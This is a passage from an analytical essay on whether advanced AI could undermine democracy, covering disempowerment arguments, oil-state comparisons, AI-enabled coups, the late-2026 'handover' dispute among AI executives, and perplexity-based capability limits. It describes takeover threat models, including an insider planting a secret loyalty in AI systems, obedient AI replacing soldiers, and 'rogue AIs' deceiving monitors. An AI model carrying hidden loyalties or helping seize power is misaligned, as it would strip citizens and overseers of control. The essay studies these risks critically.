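| Situation | θ | μ | *q* | Expected share from revolt | Share without revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt is certain to succeed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Yes |
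| AI makes the elite richer and revolt much harder | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | No |
| As in the row above, but the elite takes still more | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Revolt succeeds, but the fallen owners disable the AI that runs the economy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |

In the first case the elite must make concessions. In the second the threat of revolt has vanished, even though inequality has grown. Greater inequality by itself makes people more willing to risk a revolt, which is now worthwhile if its chance of success is above 29%, compared with 57% in the first case. But AI-powered surveillance and weapons have cut the actual chance to 20%, so people don't revolt.

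In the third case, rulers would still have some reason to keep people out of destitution, but keeping the peace would now take only 14% of income, down from 70%. In the fourth, people could win and still be worse off, because the old owners' defeat would also destroy the economy's main source of production.

These figures are invented, so they can't show whether AI makes revolt harder, but there is some evidence that it does. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and were then more successful at suppressing it. More successful suppression is still far from making revolt hopeless, and protesters can use AI too.

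The simple model also treats democracy as permanent once the elite has granted it. This matters for the argument about AI because many of the countries building it are already democracies. Even if the original threat disappears, democracy there will fail only if someone is able and willing to take the vote away or make it meaningless. Latin American elites did this repeatedly in the twentieth century, though they relied on armies of people. Acemoglu and Robinson note that many military coups there aimed specifically at reducing redistribution.

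### Losing bargaining power

People can also make rulers listen without revolting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people. In the United States, workers' pay equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people even more than elections do, but say its importance is hard to recognize because nobody has seen a society without it.

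States depend on people for money, force and administration. A government funded by taxes on wages gains when its citizens are educated and productive, but one funded by taxes on AI companies gains much less. Soldiers and police officers come from the population, so a government that treats the population too badly risks losing the loyalty of its soldiers and police. Officials and judges interpret rules and can decline to apply cruel ones.

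AI could take over all of this work without anyone setting out to disempower people, because countries and companies that kept humans in every job might fall behind their rivals. Elections could continue, and politicians would still sign laws, but they would rely on AI to draft and explain them. Protests would matter less to a state that needed little cooperation from its people. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if each AI system followed its instructions faithfully.

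Kulveit and colleagues think the state would not solve the problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People who once funded the government would depend on it for their living, which would give the government leverage over them. The researchers also expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them, and they think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

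Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument from incentives in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They think that states and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in power. The *intelligence curse* is the loss of the incentive to invest in people once AI produces the money instead. Drago and Laine accept that parents will always want human teachers, but argue that the state will no longer earn anything back by paying for schools. A state that paid its citizens a generous income might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI.

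Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, takes the argument to its extreme. Today, a rich family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profits on food, clothes and staff, paying tax at almost every step. With capable robots, the factory could instead make household servants and farm machines for the family's own use, leaving no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho thinks such families could be more detached from everyone else than feudal lords were, because lords needed peasants to grow their food. He presents this as an unlikely catastrophe.

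These arguments are persuasive about incentives but less so about what rulers would do. Parents, churches and governments spend a great deal on people who will never repay them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies' values changed with how they got their energy and food. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical, for example, and industrial ones later needed educated workers and a good deal of freedom. Such changes took generations, so even if Morris is right, people might have decades to respond, though AI could shorten that time.

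AI and robots that matched ordinary workers at lower cost would be enough to take away people's bargaining power, even if they weren't superintelligent. Carvalho thinks that wide adoption of existing or imminent systems could set off part of this process. But leverage might not fall at the same rate as employment. If AI did 95% of the work in a port, the few people doing the rest could still close it by walking out. They might even bargain harder than before, though mostly for themselves, and the general population would lose its leverage well before they did.

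### What oil wealth shows about the argument

Governments funded mostly by oil already get much of their money without needing productive citizens. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and they offer the closest thing to a test of the intelligence curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic.

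This could mean that oil damages democracy, or that countries with oil were undemocratic for other reasons. To find out which, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until the 1970s. In their analysis, oil began to hinder transitions to democracy after governments took control of the industry. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the profits. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, so the comparison with oil states would be closer if governments came to depend on those companies for revenue.

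Oil wealth does not always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that oil-rich autocrats who faced a credible danger of revolt, as in Oman, built welfare states to survive it. This supports the bargaining theory, which is worrying for the future because rulers would have less reason to build welfare states if AI removed the danger of revolt.

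Norway has done much better than either. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and its oil fund held more than $300,000 for every Norwegian when Drago and Laine wrote. Long before it found oil, Norway had an honest civil service, an active press and a democracy that had been stable since 1905. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not.

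This is encouraging for countries that are democracies before AI replaces most work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, staff its army and pay most of its taxes. No oil state has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with machines. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI doesn't run out. AI may be less dangerous than oil in one way, because it might make citizens more capable if they can afford it and control how it works for them, which oil exports don't do.

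### Voters with little to withhold

Pensions are also evidence that governments care about more than economic leverage and force. Most pensioners have stopped working, they do not serve in the army, and as a group they are unlikely to revolt, yet pensions are among the largest budget items in most rich democracies. In Britain since 2011, governments have in almost every year raised the state pension by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. Carvalho himself says that advanced economies built welfare states, including pensions, to head off socialist revolution. But their obligations kept growing long after anyone expected a revolution, until, he says, they were largely unsustainable.

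The most likely explanation is that pensioners vote at higher rates than young people. Legal power can evidently protect people who have little other power, which seriously weakens the view that votes merely reflect economic strength.

But workers are pensioners' allies, because they expect to grow old and many would have to support their parents if the state did not. Pensioners also live in countries whose governments still depend on millions of workers and soldiers, so those governments cannot cancel elections just to save money on pensions. If nearly everyone depended on the state as pensioners do, that protection would be missing. The test therefore shows only that votes can replace economic leverage for part of a population.

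### A small group with loyal AI

People would probably lose their bargaining power over years, but a coup could take days. Any ruler who wants to seize absolute power today needs many people's help, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow and failed partly because the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building.

AI could end rulers' dependence on people, according to Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He explained how in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and civil servants can delay dubious ones or question whether they are legal. But developers could build AI to obey completely, and a leader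 with enough of it would no longer have to persuade anyone.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly fill the army and the government with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty before others deploy them. This is especially troubling because the generals who deployed such a system would think it was loyal to them. Finally, a few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better at planning, hacking and designing weapons than anything their opponents have.

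Davidson thinks the best AI may stay inside the companies that build it. During a period of recursive self-improvement, a company might use its strongest systems to build better ones instead of selling them. Software improvements don't require new data centers, which the public could see. A few hundred or a few thousand people could then control the most powerful technology in the world, and almost nobody else would know how capable it had become.

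Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, considers a different threat to democracy in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He fears "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not any human intended it. Making AI perfectly obedient would solve that problem but worsen the danger of coups that Davidson describes, while AI that decides for itself which orders to obey is harder for anyone to control. One solution may be an AI system that refuses to help with a coup but still lets people correct it or switch it off. That would work only if the plotters could not simply retrain it, so outsiders would need some way to check what a company or an army had done to its systems.

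Hadshar, who also works at Forethought, doubts that a coup is necessary. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections. Political parties use biased AI from big technology companies to choose their candidates, who compete by offering better payments to people without jobs. People are getting richer and do not object. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone hears about both. This democracy would come close to passing the minimal test because citizens could still remove their officials, but they could not remove the oligarchs who made the important decisions.

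The main objection, which Hadshar takes seriously, is that nearly everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including some of today's elite, and so has a reason to stop it. Hadshar replies that change may come too fast, that wars and unemployment may distract people, and that the winners could buy off some opponents. People might also have trouble telling a permanent shift of power from ordinary corruption. All of this is plausible, but people have noticed and resisted many attempts to concentrate power, and the warnings about AI have at least come early.

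How capable the AI must be depends on who uses it. A president who already commands an army needs systems good enough to replace reluctant soldiers and officials, which may not require superintelligence. A company with no army would need a much greater advantage over everyone else, which probably does require it. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stayed at its level of late 2025, extreme concentration of power would not be much of a worry.

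Most of the remedies involve keeping AI under the control of more than one group. Hadshar wants courts, legislatures and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have access to the best systems, and is wary of putting all development into one international institution. Bengio proposes that an international network of laboratories develop safe and defensive AI. Spreading powerful AI widely makes a coup harder but gives more people the means to do harm, so neither complete concentration nor unlimited access is safe.

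### Decisions that people cannot check

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, think democracies might give up power out of convenience, without ever deciding to. Their 2024 paper, *AGI and Democracy*, defines AGI as a system that performs any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They reason that if such a system is better than most people at everything, it will also be better at governing, and people will want to use it. A school might start by letting it set the timetable, and a ministry might let it enforce safety rules. As it does well, people will let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually set society's priorities.

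They do not think human supervision would prevent this. Decades of research on automation show that people who watch a reliable machine stop paying attention and lose the skill they would need to take over. Making AI controllable is therefore not enough if nobody uses the controls. They also reject using some AGI systems to watch the others, and insist that institutions run by people must control them.

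Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that this danger does not depend on advanced AI. From 2016 the government used an automated method to find people it thought had received too much in welfare. The method assumed that each person's annual income was spread evenly across the year, and the government sent demands for repayment to hundreds of thousands of people. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The checks eventually worked, but they took about three years to stop a calculation that was easy to understand. A court would have a much harder time with a decision that nobody in the government could explain.

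Kulveit and colleagues expect the law to become harder to understand. If AI drafts and interprets most legislation, ordinary citizens may need AI to understand the rules, and officials may need more AI to review its decisions.

Democracies may also be too slow. Davidson suggests that technology and political crises might move about ten times faster than they used to, so taking one day to decide would set a government back as much as a ten-day delay does now. Parliaments are slow partly because they consult people who disagree, so the easiest way to speed them up is to consult fewer people. Davidson considers it extremely dangerous to give a single leader that much authority and would rather use AI inside democratic institutions. For instance, if Britain and Germany wanted an arms agreement, each could explain its needs to an AI system. The two systems could work through thousands of possible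 deals in a day, and elected leaders would make the final choice.

This is a sensible proposal, but Lazar and Pascal's objection applies to it. A minister who has a day to judge a treaty chosen from thousands of alternatives may have little choice but to sign it. Having their own AI, from a different developer, would help legislatures look for what the negotiators had missed. Some decisions, such as going to war, may be worth making slowly even when that puts a country at a disadvantage.

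### How AI could make democracy stronger

AI could also give citizens abilities that only governments and rich organizations have had. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes early examples. In 2024, congressional candidates with little money used AI to make personalized calls and write frequent blog posts, and a candidate for governor of Tokyo used an AI avatar to answer more than 8,000 questions from voters. Local legislators with hardly any staff can now use AI to help draft bills, where they used to rely on lobbyists.

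But Schneier and Sanders also point out that automation gives the people at the top more control over what happens below them. New leaders have always found it hard to impose their will on a large civil service. If AI does its work, they need only change the AI's instructions. This is a much milder form of what Davidson fears, the loss of people who can refuse orders, and it can happen legally with AI that already exists.

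The political economist Andrew Hall is more ambitious. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in Hall's newsletter *Free Systems*, "political superintelligence" means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand the world and act on it more effectively, not a machine that governs. Hall compares AI to the printing press, which made information easier to get and so helped bring about modern democracy. One study of American newspapers found that where local coverage was better, voters knew more about their representatives, and the representatives worked harder. Hall hopes AI will do the same on a larger scale. Every citizen could have an AI delegate that followed school board meetings, claimed benefits the citizen had overlooked and reported what elected officials did between elections.

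Hall acknowledges that this is a long way off. In Hall's experiments, AI agents that did repetitive work changed the political opinions they expressed. Others changed their advice on how to vote at shareholder meetings when Hall reworded the proposals slightly. A group of agents that Hall asked to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done. Better engineering may fix these faults, but ownership is a harder problem because companies control the AI that any delegate would run on. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told such a delegate to file a complaint against the company that made it. Hall wants outsiders to be able to verify that a delegate follows its user and not its maker. Hall also wants binding limits on AI companies to replace the rules they write for themselves and can change at will.

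Better information helps citizens only if officials face consequences for ignoring them. Voters can remove such officials as long as those in office count votes honestly and leave when they lose. AI could also help by making fraud and corruption easier to expose, but it could not force a government with a loyal automated army to step down. The hopeful case is therefore a stronger response to the worry that decisions are too complex to check than to the other two worries.

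The outcome also depends on people acting while they still have something to bargain with. Carvalho is pessimistic, but he proposes stronger competition law to limit the economic power of AI companies, and choosing some legislators by lottery to make legislatures harder to capture. Schneier and Sanders give the example of Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023. Because the studios still needed them, the writers won limits on how studios could use AI to displace them, along with the right to use it themselves.

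## The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people in the AI industry expect the public to give up power willingly. They think AI will one day govern so much better than humans that people would die if they refused its rule, so the sensible choice would be to give it lasting authority. Measuring how well AI governs cannot by itself settle whether that would be right, because a machine could govern better than people and still have no right to rule.

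### Rule by the most competent

The argument for handover dates back about 2,400 years to Plato's *Republic*, which compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, although none has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one man who has studied it as a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people and the stargazer for the philosopher. Plato concluded that cities' troubles would not end until philosophers ruled. He wanted future rulers to train until they were fifty, and he forbade the city's guardians to own private property so that they would not rule for profit.

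The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this idea *guardianship*, and in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he described it as the perennial alternative to democracy. Guardians would need to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and want to do so. Dahl doubted that anyone could be relied on for all of this, and argued that technical skill is only part of what governing requires. An engineer can estimate how many deaths a flood barrier would prevent, but engineering skill can't determine how much a town should give up in schools and clinics to pay for it.

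Dahl also rejected the comparison of rulers to doctors, because citizens ruled by guardians would give up the final say over decisions. Patients delegate decisions to a doctor but keep the final say, since they choose the doctor and can refuse treatment.

Part of this case depends on the failings of human guardians, who have families, careers and a social class to protect. A machine might have none of these, and one that talked with every citizen might know more about what people want than any parliament does. Dahl's point about the final say still applies, however good the guardian is.

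The philosopher David Estlund grants advocates of guardianship even more, accepting in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But he denies that those people should therefore rule, and replies to the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Understanding nutrition doesn't give someone the right to decide what their neighbors eat. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will not agree on who is wise enough to rule them.

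This objection does not weaken as AI improves. If a company in California announced that its system was the wisest ruler available, Catholics, Marxists and libertarians could all reasonably ask whose standards of wisdom the company was using.

It has critics. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be ruled incompetently, just as a defendant should not have to accept the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence. Estlund himself discusses a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders passengers to help the injured. Nobody elected her, but the passengers ought to obey, and Estlund explains this by arguing that it would be wrong of them to refuse consent. An advocate of AI rule could say that preventable disease and war put the world in a similar emergency. But the attendant's authority lasts only as long as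 the emergency, and the passengers can see for themselves what needs doing, so the example supports giving AI temporary powers in a crisis but not making it a permanent government.

### Handover as the hopeful scenario

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big laboratories who expected a machine, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't prefer this but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found such views common there. People call the position *handoverism*. A smaller group goes further and would accept humanity's disappearance if something better replaced it.

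The blogger Scott Alexander defends handover in his essay *Against Against Handover*. He describes several versions, and Teslo reads him as favoring the fifth, titled "God". If people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such a machine was benevolent, and Alexander's phrase "to our own satisfaction" doesn't specify whose satisfaction counts. Also, because many people want to govern themselves, a machine fully aligned with them might refuse to govern them.

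*AI 2040: Plan A* is a much more detailed proposal by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, and a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the proceeds. According to a footnote, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s in this scenario.

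Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover so far. It is also more cautious than Alexander's prompt, since it gives people ten more years to prepare. One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario ignores the obvious possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. If that happened, a president would have far more say over any handover than the researchers who planned it.

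Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, opposes any handover of decisions to AI. Ball adapted *The Silent Consensus* (2026) from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, and noted that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson reported on the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball told the audience that people in the industry largely expect AI to take over running companies and governments. He said this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good.

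The claim that handing decisions to AI is good needs a moral argument, while the claim that it is inevitable depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. Ball gave one reason to doubt that forecast. He said that people who thought the handover inevitable five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is fair evidence about how fast the handover will happen, but little evidence about whether it eventually will. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and he thinks society may have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones.

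Ball's alternative is still only an outline. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) worries mainly that rulers will stop needing people's cooperation, and he wants human institutions to keep primacy in world affairs. He also wants high-stakes AI actions that affect bystanders to be traceable to a responsible human or a human-controlled organization. People would then know whom to blame, but the responsible human might still not have understood the decision.

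### The Axios report and the replies

This argument reached a much wider public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026). Mills wrote that it was common at Anthropic to believe people should give up some of their decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep control. "Some employees" could mean a handful or a large part of the staff.

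Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

- In November 2024, he said AI systems might one day lead research projects and order humans around.
- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described one possible economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks makes sense to reward in humans. He added that these judgments could derive from human values.
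- In February 2026, he told *The New York Times* that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", although society would need time to adapt.
- The same month, he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first.

He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

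Mills contrasted these remarks with statements by rival executives, none of whom had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". In an interview on 18 November, Altman said control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea".

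Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he believes people should surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. This is close to Estlund's position. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Axios stood by its story.

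Amodei's denial does not quite contradict the report. He answered a question about his own beliefs, while the report's most striking claim was about what some of his employees believe. He also rejected surrendering "free will", a phrase from the Axios headline, whereas the view Mills attributed to the employees was about authority over decisions.

He then distinguished governing from completing tasks. Driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish are tasks, he said, and letting AI do them would often save lives. He thought some uses of AI might need to slow down or stop, to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

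Amodei's distinction is much like Dahl's between delegating a decision and giving up the final say. It works for the car, whose passenger chooses the destination and can get out, but less well for some of Amodei's earlier examples. An AI that decided what to reward in humans would be settling one of the main questions of politics, even if this looked like a task. Delegating many tasks to AI can also gradually amount to letting it govern, which is what Lazar and Pascal fear.

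Every executive in this exchange has something to sell, and the independent writers have readers to keep.

| Speaker | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI should complete more tasks but never govern | His company had listed its shares the week before, and they fell below their first-day price on the day of the report |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | People must keep control of the future | OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and staff |
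| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Society should not accept a handover | Meta also competes with Anthropic |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | Handover is neither good nor inevitable | OpenAI employs him and publishes his essays |
| Scott Alexander | Handover to a fully aligned AI could be right | He sells subscriptions to his newsletter and co-wrote *AI 2027* |
| Ruxandra Teslo | Handover leaves little room for self-determination | Paying subscribers support the newsletter |

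*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) gives the details about the shares and reports Amodei's countercharge that rivals were engaged in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating slogans about human control without building different products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft and also has products to sell, sided with him on this. The charge has some merit, since all these companies sell agents that do more and more work without people, but it also applies to Anthropic.

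Williams (2026) doubts the denials. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support handover, with a larger share inside the companies. The estimate is probably rough because Teslo is so new to the city.

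Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is unwanted, but thinks they have nothing better to offer. He considers the suggested alternatives either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all. If he is right, a company that opposes handover while racing to build superintelligence has not yet explained how it can do both.

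### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and Brockman gave a partial answer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

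*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the proposal's two principles. The first is that AI laboratories would agree on shared limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each new threshold. Where the first threshold is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

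The reasoning differs from the usual case for alignment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Alexander would trust a godlike machine once people were satisfied that it was aligned, whereas Altman and Brockman would not let AI get that far beyond human understanding until people could manage it. Dahl might have preferred their approach, because people can hardly keep the final say over decisions they cannot understand.

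Amodei made a different proposal on the same day, a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and from then on would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A speed limit gives people time to adapt but doesn't set a point where progress must stop, and limits that loosen over time might not either. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, calls the company's version a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

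That criticism is a little harsh, because a rule that requires proof of safety before each step could stop a laboratory that had none. Whether it would do so depends on where the first limit is, who checks that laboratories obey it, and what happens to one that does not. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman specify none of these. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is democratic, but they do not say how society would decide. It is also unclear whether "human abilities" include what people can do with AI's help, in which case every improvement in AI would raise the limit on AI.

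OpenAI has a commercial reason to want shared rules. It says its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and a common limit would hold back the leading company, which many people in the industry think is Anthropic. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it, but rivals will want someone other than OpenAI to set the limit.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests basing the limits on *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

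perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.25 scores 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely answers. A model that gives one correct token 0.5 and the next 0.125 also scores 4, because the score depends on the product of the probabilities. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using this score. He says that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction can require real understanding. To predict the murderer's name on the last page of a detective story, for example, a model has to work out who did it. The score also has an advantage over limits on computing power, because it reflects the gains companies make by using the same computers more efficiently.

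Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores as *log-perplexity*, the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of them. The last two columns below show the converted scores, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
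| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

It is hard to see from these numbers why a score of 47% should bring groundbreaking mathematics when 40% did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator would have the same trouble, because to set the right limit it would need to know beforehand what a model just below that limit could do.

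The score also misses what companies add after a model has learned to predict text. They train it to carry out tasks and to reason step by step before answering, and Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning does not lower perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning, which a limit based on perplexity would have almost entirely missed.

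Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this problem using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that the result would hold for them, and a cap would give companies a strong reason to put more effort into everything it did not cover.

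Comparing models from different companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a page into 100 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 1, and another splits it into 80 tokens and predicts the whole page equally well. The second model's average log-perplexity is 1.25, so its perplexity is 3.49 instead of 2.72, which makes it look worse. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the result would still depend on the test text and whether a model had seen it before.

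A limit "relative to people" also needs a human score, and perplexity is a poor measure for that comparison. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris and three colleagues, found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. By that measure, AI overtook humans years ago, long before anyone had to worry about losing control to it.

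The abilities that matter for control include planning, persuasion, hacking and deceiving a monitor. A model needs some skill at prediction to do any of these well, but two models with the same perplexity, a measure of that skill, could differ greatly in all of them. Perplexity also stays the same whether a company runs one copy or a million, and whether or not those copies can move money. It would be useful as an early warning that a stronger model is coming, and Mowshowitz and some researchers at METR, the testing organization, welcome it in roughly that role. A limit meant to keep people in control would also need direct tests of dangerous abilities and evidence that people can still understand and stop the system.

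### Better outcomes

Mills reports that proponents of handing decisions to AI base their case on results, with self-driving cars as an example. They argue that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

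Everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, so crash statistics can show which driver is safer. But governments mostly face choices in which people want different things, such as higher pensions or lower taxes, and no similar statistic can decide between them. Citizens also couldn't judge whether things had improved under an AI ruler unless they understood what it was doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science at all.

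People could also get most of the benefits without a handover by letting AI advise and keeping a veto. Suppose AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are good and 5 are bad, and people wrongly reject 10 of the good ones and catch 2 of the bad ones. The veto is then worth having if a bad decision does more than five times as much harm as a good one does good. That is easy to believe if the bad decisions include starting a war. But if AI improves until only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is bad, and people keep rejecting a tenth of the good ones, they will reject about 100 good recommendations to catch at most one bad one. The case for human control based on results alone therefore weakens as AI improves, so defenders of human control also need an argument like Estlund's.

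People may want more than prosperity. In October 2026, the columnist Ezra Klein asked readers of *The New York Times* whether they would press a button that brought new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery if it meant permanently giving up control. Klein leaned toward no, because people also want recognition and struggle. In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Fondacaro (2026) replies that this is the view of people at the top. Fondacaro argues that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do, and that what matters to them is which institutions and markets AI enters.

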